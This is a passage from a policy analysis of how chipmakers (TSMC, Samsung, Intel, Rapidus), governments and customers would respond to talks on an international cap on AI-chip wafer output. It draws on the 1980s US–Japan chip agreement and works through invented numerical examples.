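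Their investment plans do not suggest that they acted on such a guess. In December 1987, Sieg's *Japanese rein in chip output* reported that Toshiba planned to invest 30 billion yen that financial year, down from 53 billion the year before. NEC planned to keep its spending at 40 billion. Hitachi and Mitsubishi planned moderate increases, and Fujitsu had raised its plan from 26 to 32 billion. Overall, the companies were avoiding a repeat of their huge expansion in 1984–85, which had left them with too many fabs when demand fell.

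They had good reasons for restraint apart from that memory. MITI was watching their investment plans, and in April 1987 President Reagan had imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, chosen to hurt the main chipmakers. A company that expanded to win a larger quota would have risked further sanctions on itself and its rivals.

Both governments also agreed to refrain from policies that stimulated "inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity", according to GATT's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (1986). The clause gave no figure for what counted as inordinate, and it applied to government programmes but not to companies investing their own money. A standstill on AI fabs would need to cover both.

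Companies instead found ways around the price rules. Japanese firms opened fabs in the United States, where the minimum prices did not apply. Motorola agreed to buy dies from Toshiba, assemble them in Malaysia and ship the finished chips to America, which also avoided the minimum prices. Some companies that struggled to sell in the United States pushed more chips into Japan, where prices fell by about 16 percent, a MITI official said in the Los Angeles Times' *MITI Plans to Drive Up Chip Prices*. A cap that counted wafers at the fab that processed them would close off Motorola's route, because moving assembly elsewhere would not change the count.

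Limited supply then brought the restrained producers large profits. The price of a 256-kilobit DRAM chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later, partly because computer sales had recovered. Market analysts estimated that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in profit on one-megabit chips in 1988. Irwin calls such gains implicit quota rents. Any producer that expected them in 1986 would have wanted as large a share as possible, but few people could have predicted a shortage during the industry's slump.

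The high prices also drew in producers outside the agreement, and South Korea's Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai entered the market faster. In 1988, the GATT panel ruled against Japan's monitoring of export prices. The following March, Japan announced that it would abolish the committee that issued the production forecasts, according to SUNS (1989).

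## How TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus would respond to talks on a cap

Japan's memory makers had too many fabs and too few buyers when they faced informal limits in 1987, whereas today's makers of AI chips can't keep up with their orders. Outside China, four companies would have the most at stake in talks on an AI wafer cap. TSMC makes nearly all the chips in question, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States want more of the business, and Rapidus of Japan has yet to sell a chip. No such talks are known as of early December 2026, so the four companies' responses can only be inferred from their plans, their incentives and the earlier cases.

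### Where the four companies stand

None of the four companies publishes its AI wafer output. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing made up 68 percent of TSMC's $46.7 billion in revenue (earnings call transcript in Wallstreetcn, *台积电法说会*, 2026). The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of all foundry revenue at 72.5 percent in the second quarter and Samsung's at 5.9 percent (reported in 권, *삼성전자 美 테일러 2공장 착공…TSMC도 가세, 파운드리 격전지로*, 2026). Those shares cover every kind of chip, so they probably understate TSMC's lead in AI.

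TSMC told analysts in October that it was expanding faster than ever, with nearly 20 fabs under construction. Over the next few years it plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad. It expects to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and its yearly capacity for two-nanometre chips should more than double in 2027. TSMC usually stopped adding capacity to a process once it reached its target, but it is now adding three new fabs for its three-nanometre process because customers want more than it can make.

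Samsung's first fab in Taylor, Texas, may begin trial runs in the second half of December (Wang, 2026, *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December*). Customers had reportedly booked all of its capacity by September (Wang, 2026, *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins*). In July Samsung promised to break ground on a second Taylor fab by the end of the year (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor*). Builders have reportedly started on the second fab, which would be about 50 percent larger than the first.

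Intel mostly makes its own processors. In July it told investors that it was short of capacity rather than customers, and it raised its planned investment for 2026 to more than $20 billion, according to *Intel says supply, not demand, is its ceiling* (Hsiao, 2026). But its foundry division lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter and still had unfinished work on outside customers' programmes, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026).

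Rapidus has received 2.6 trillion yen from the Japanese government but has no commercial output (TechNews, *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資*, 2026). In July it had about 60 potential customers, none of which had committed to buying in volume (James, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026). On 3 December it postponed some of its advanced chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, saying that AI had raised customers' requirements (凤凰网, *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产*, 2026). The delayed chips are for AI data centres. Simpler two-nanometre chips, for uses such as cars and robots, are still due between October 2027 and March 2028 (Global Times, *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货*, 2026).

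| Company | New plant or process | Planned start of volume output |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Three-nanometre fab in Tainan | First half of 2027 |
| TSMC | Second Arizona fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC | Another three-nanometre fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| TSMC | Second fab in Japan | 2028 |
| Samsung | First Taylor fab | 2027 |
| Samsung | Second Taylor fab | 2030 |
| Intel | 14A process | 2028 |
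| Rapidus | AI data-centre chips from its first fab | Year to March 2029, or later |
| Rapidus | Second fab | 2029 |

The Intel date comes from *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (Shilov, 2026). The plan for a second Rapidus fab comes from Japanese press reports that TrendForce (2025) relayed. Rapidus set its date for that fab before the latest delay, so it may be outdated.

The choice of reference year would matter a lot to these companies. If governments measured output in 2027, Samsung's first Taylor fab and TSMC's second in Arizona would only just have started. A 2028 reference year would include some output from every TSMC fab in the table but none from Samsung's second Taylor fab, and probably little or none from Rapidus.

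### A worked example

Suppose governments set a fixed cap of 100 units a year and divide it among chipmakers in proportion to their past output. TSMC's baseline is 90, Samsung's is 6, Intel's is 4 and Rapidus's is 0. These figures are invented, and they leave out China's foundries, which a real cap would have to cover. Suppose also that Samsung, Intel and Rapidus each add 5 units to their baselines before the reference period closes.

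| | Original baseline and quota | Baseline after the rivals expand | New quota | Change in quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 90 | 90 | 78.3 | −11.7 |
| Samsung | 6 | 11 | 9.6 | +3.6 |
| Intel | 4 | 9 | 7.8 | +3.8 |
| Rapidus | 0 | 5 | 4.3 | +4.3 |

To keep 90 percent of the cap, TSMC would need nine units of baseline for every unit its rivals have. Its rivals now have 25 units, so TSMC would need 225, which means adding 135 to offset the 15 they added. At the original baselines, one more unit of baseline would raise TSMC's quota by only about 0.1 units, compared with 0.94 for Samsung, 0.96 for Intel and almost a full unit for Rapidus.

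TSMC's ordinary growth would protect part of its share. If it reached 120 units through expansion it had already planned, its quota would be 82.8 units even after its rivals' surge in output. But if governments counted only output from before the talks, it would keep all 90 units and spend money only on lobbying. TSMC should therefore press for an early reference year and a narrow definition of an AI wafer, rather than join its rivals in racing to raise output.

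On those terms TSMC might even welcome a cap. Suppose it would have made 120 units without one. To make the same total profit, it would need a third more profit per wafer with a quota of 90, and about 53 percent more with a quota of 78.3. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7 percent in the third quarter, so if the cost of a wafer didn't change, price rises of roughly 20 and 31 percent would be enough. The rises would need to be somewhat larger in practice, because idle fabs would raise the cost of each wafer TSMC still made. Such increases seem possible, since buyers of AI chips have few other suppliers, and the refrigerant R32 became about five times as expensive under China's quotas.

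### What the rivals would ask for

Samsung and Intel would want a reference period late enough to include their new capacity, and a broad definition of an AI wafer. For Samsung, a broad definition could cover the base dies it makes for high-bandwidth memory on its four-nanometre process, and Tesla's next chip for self-driving cars, which it will make at Taylor under a $16.5 billion contract. TSMC told analysts that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are increasing demand for ordinary processors as well as accelerators. Intel could cite this to argue that its server processors belong in the baseline.

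Rapidus has no AI output to count and may have none before 2029, so its best hope is instead a baseline that includes planned capacity. The next table shows the example under three rules, again with invented figures. In the example, TSMC, Samsung and Intel expand by 2028, and Rapidus has made no AI wafers by then.

| | Output in the last full year before talks | Output in 2028, announced in advance | Capacity, including plants under construction |
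|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Baseline 90, quota 90 | Baseline 120, quota 85.7 | Baseline 150, quota 75 |
| Samsung | Baseline 6, quota 6 | Baseline 11, quota 7.9 | Baseline 20, quota 10 |
| Intel | Baseline 4, quota 4 | Baseline 9, quota 6.4 | Baseline 15, quota 7.5 |
| Rapidus | Baseline 0, quota 0 | Baseline 0, quota 0 | Baseline 15, quota 7.5 |

In this example, Rapidus gets the same quota as Intel under the capacity rule and nothing under the other two. The third column assumes that TSMC's rivals have more capacity under construction, relative to their current output, than TSMC does. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs on the way, so it could lose less than that column shows.

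Rapidus could claim a large quota based on the business plan it has already submitted to Japan's economy ministry. The plan starts at 6,000 wafers a month and reaches 25,000 within about a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027*. The 25,000 wafers would equal about 9 percent of the three- and two-nanometre capacity that Global Semi Research and Borecraft estimated for TSMC at the end of 2026. Yet Rapidus is reportedly having trouble making working memory cells, a basic part of any processor (Shilov 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). If companies could lease quota to one another, Rapidus could earn money from its quota without ever solving that problem. Governments could prevent this by cancelling any quota that its holder did not use within a few years.

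A clause like the one the Montreal negotiators wrote for half-built plants would help some of these projects. Rapidus's first fab would qualify, since it already exists and has public funding. Its second would not qualify if governments set the cutoff today, because construction isn't due to start before the fiscal year that begins in April 2027. Samsung's second Taylor fab would meet the same cutoff by a few weeks.

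### How a proportional cap changes TSMC's position

Under a proportional cap set at 100 percent of the summed baselines, TSMC would gain about ten times as much quota from an extra unit of baseline as under the fixed cap, and its rivals' growth would not reduce its quota. TSMC would then have little reason to insist on an early reference year, and might prefer a late one that included its new fabs.

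If governments aimed to cut output by a fifth, the original figures would give a limit of 80 units. If the three rivals each add 5 units and TSMC adds 9, or a tenth of its output, the baselines sum to 124 and the limit rises to 99.2, almost the original total of 100. TSMC accounts for 7.2 of the extra 19.2 units, even though its output grew by a far smaller percentage than Samsung's or Intel's.

TSMC would still have some reason to challenge inflated claims. Every extra wafer a rival is allowed to sell lowers the price of AI wafers. This hurts TSMC most because it sells the most, while a small producer loses little. TSMC would probably want generous credit for its own new fabs and strict audits of those of its rivals.

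### Would talks speed up building or slow it down?

The companies may already be building as fast as they can, in which case they couldn't respond to talks by building much faster. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that supply was still far short of demand, that customers kept raising their orders, and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Samsung expects its eight-nanometre and finer lines to run above 100 percent of capacity in 2027 (권 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*). ASML has a long queue for its machines.

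Chipmakers with full fabs can still change what they make. Smartphones bring in 21 percent of TSMC's revenue. If TSMC shifted a quarter of that business to AI customers, its AI sales would rise by about 8 percent, judging by revenue. But in the example, its quota would rise by less than one unit, and it would have to let down its phone customers. Samsung and Intel would gain much more quota from each wafer they switched, so they are the most likely to neglect phones or laptops to build a record of AI production.

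Talks could also discourage companies from building fabs, since a new fab might not be allowed to make AI chips under a cap. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, slightly less than the one TSMC is considering in Texas, and would earn $26 billion over its life, in today's money, without a cap. Under a cap, it would earn $40 billion if it had quota, because AI chips would be scarce, and $8 billion from other chips if it didn't. These earnings figures are invented.

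| Chance of a cap | Expected profit if the fab earns no quota | Expected profit if the fab earns quota |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| One in three | $0 | $10.7 billion |
| One in two | −$3 billion | $13 billion |

The same talks could therefore stop one fab and speed up another, depending on whether each would count toward the baseline. With an early cutoff, the company would cancel this fab if it put the chance of a cap above one in three. If governments instead count plants under construction, the fab becomes more attractive as a cap becomes more likely.

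A quota also removes one of the industry's usual fears, that of a glut. Chipmakers have often built too much at the same time, causing prices to collapse, as Japan's memory makers did in the mid-1980s. TSMC now sends its own staff to check that American data centres are being built on schedule and will have power. Under a fixed cap, rivals could build as many fabs as they liked without flooding the market, because they could not run them all on AI chips. A company with a good record would be safe from that kind of glut, but not from a collapse in demand. If buyers wanted only 70 units under a cap of 100, the right to make one more would be worth nothing.

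### Six months, two years and five years

Over six months, the shortage should matter far more than the talks. No company could add much output in that time, and most could already sell whatever they made. The talks would mainly lead companies to announce plans, sign contracts, order machines and argue about definitions, though a few might also change their product mix. TSMC would focus mostly on lobbying negotiators.

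If the reference period is still open, the prospect of a larger quota should outweigh the fear of stranded fabs over two years. Samsung and Intel could install tools in existing buildings and bring orders forward. They have already spent much of the money, and there is demand for the output. If the cutoff has already passed, expanding would no longer earn a larger quota, but the companies would probably keep finishing their fabs to meet ordinary demand.

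Over five years, talks on a cap should do more to deter companies from starting new fabs than to encourage them. A company would have to commit billions of dollars to a plant that would reach full output long after the likely reference period, with a real chance that it could not use the plant for AI. Samsung has said it is considering more fabs beyond the second at Taylor, and those would be among the first at risk. If governments counted planned capacity or kept updating the baselines, the talks would instead encourage new fabs, because those fabs would earn a company more quota.

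The two-year judgement is the least certain of these because it depends on a date that governments would control. All the judgements also assume that companies take the talks seriously. If executives see only a one-in-twenty chance of a cap, the fab in the table earns an expected $5.1 billion without quota and $6.7 billion with it, so they would build it either way.

### The fall in AI shares

The autumn of 2026 was a rough test of how firm the building plans are. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. If the companies were ready to cancel fabs as soon as their prospects worsened, we would expect some of them to have cut back then.

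None of the four is known to have scaled back because of talks on a cap. Builders reportedly began work on Samsung's second Taylor fab in November. Late that month, Reuters reported that TSMC had applied for tax relief on a possible $22.6 billion fab in Texas. Intel had the clearest reason to scale back. At the end of October it warned that it would probably generate no free cash flow in 2027, and its shares plunged (Ehsan, 2026, *Intel Just Warned It Probably Won’t Generate Free Cash Flow Next Year*). In early December it was still set to increase spending on new capacity (Shilov, 2026, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*). Rapidus did postpone its AI chips, but for technical reasons.

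The test is weak in some respects, because two months is a short time in an industry that plans years ahead, and companies rarely abandon a half-built fab. TSMC also has little need to raise money on the stock market, since its operations brought in about 920 billion Taiwan dollars in the third quarter, more than twice the 443 billion it invested. A better test will come when TSMC announces its investment for 2027. In October, analysts expected an average of $75 billion, and a much lower figure would suggest that the plans are less firm than they look.

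So far, the evidence suggests that early talks would not stop the fabs already under way.

### Host governments

A possible cap deters companies less from building fabs when they receive subsidies, because taxpayers bear part of the loss if a fab ends up idle. Rapidus is the extreme case. A private company with no AI output and no committed customers would struggle to raise money while facing a possible cap, but Rapidus may not need to persuade private investors. Japan has declared a five-year period of concentrated investment, starting in the next fiscal year, in 17 industries that include AI and semiconductors. If talks opened during that period, Japan would be negotiating a limit on chip production while funding an increase in it.

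The United States would have a similar conflict. The Trump administration wants American fabs to meet 40 percent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, according to the Stimson Center. In a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide them another $250 billion in credit. Local incentives are much smaller. The Texas tax relief would save TSMC about $354 million, or 1.6 percent of the fab's cost, so it is more likely to affect where TSMC builds than whether it does.

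Governments would also have to decide whether a wafer that TSMC makes in Arizona belongs to Taiwan's baseline or America's. If they gave quotas to countries according to where the fabs are, countries would compete to attract existing production as well as to expand it. Suppose fabs in America make 14 of the world's 100 units, which would give America 14% of the quota. If companies build fabs there that add 5 units to world output, America's share rises to 18.1% (19 of 105). If TSMC instead moves 5 units from Taiwan to Arizona, America's share rises to 19%, and the whole increase comes out of Taiwan's share. Washington would then have reason to delay the cutoff date until the Arizona fabs were running, while Taipei would want an early date or quotas that belonged to companies.

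### Customers

Nvidia owns no fabs, so under a cap its sales would depend on its suppliers' quotas. If TSMC held 90 percent of the quota, Nvidia and its competitors could buy few wafers elsewhere when TSMC raised its prices. They would therefore benefit from helping Samsung or Intel build a larger production record before the cutoff.

Customers can raise Intel's quota without increasing total output. In the example, if they move 5 units of orders from TSMC to Intel, Intel's quota rises from 4 to 9. If Intel adds 5 units of new output instead, its quota rises only to 8.6. A few large orders could therefore change how the cap is divided more cheaply than a new fab could, as long as Intel had the capacity and could make the chips well. TSMC would resist, and Wei told analysts that the company had no intention of leaving business to others.

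Some customers are already offering this kind of support for ordinary commercial reasons. On 1 December, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said some of its foundry customers were considering buying stakes in the company, according to EconoTimes' *Intel CFO Says Foundry Clients Are Considering Equity Investments* (2026). Customers are also considering paying in advance to secure capacity. Intel said it did not need to raise money. Talks on a cap would give these customers another reason to go ahead.

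A customer that had paid for a fab might also claim the quota for itself. Wei said that TSMC was discussing cooperation with Terafab, the chip plant that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build, and insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab involved. If TSMC ran a fab that it didn't own, both it and the owner could claim the same wafers for their baselines. Governments could instead give quotas to the companies that design AI chips. That would settle some of these disputes, but Nvidia and its competitors would then race to raise their own baselines, which they could do simply by ordering more wafers.

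### Chips made before a cap

If chipmakers raise output before a cap to increase their baselines, they add to the stock of computing power that the cap is supposed to limit, because AI chips keep working for years. When an oil exporter pumps more for the same reason, consumers burn the extra oil within months.

Suppose chipmakers produce 30, 60 and 100 units in the three years before a cap, and all of those chips are still running when it starts. The stock is then 190 units. If a race to produce before the cap adds 15 units in the final year, the stock is 205, about 8 percent larger. Under a cap of 50 units a year, those 15 units equal more than three months of permitted production, and under a tighter cap they would equal more.

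Slow talks could do more damage than the race, as they probably did with jack mackerel. If output would have grown to 130 units the following year without any gaming, delaying the cap by a year allows 80 more units than the cap would have, over five times what the race added.

Chips made before an agreement would also be harder to monitor, because no inspector would have tracked them from the fab. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find them through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

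It would take few chips to break the agreement. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and a thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would reach that limit in less than 12 days. At 42 working dies a wafer, the figure in the earlier example, 24 wafers would supply a thousand dies, and TSMC can process well over 100,000 three-nanometre wafers a month. The world already has far more than enough chips, so a race would make little difference to whether somebody with hidden chips could break the rule. A race would matter more if the agreement collapsed, because every country could then use its whole stock.

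Governments could subtract the extra chips from later quotas. In the four-company example, Samsung made 5 extra units and gained 3.6 units of quota a year. If governments deducted the 5 units from its quota once, the total stock would return to the level it should have been, but Samsung would still have a net gain after about 17 months. To remove that gain, governments would have to refuse credit for the extra output, and so decide how much Samsung would have made without the talks.
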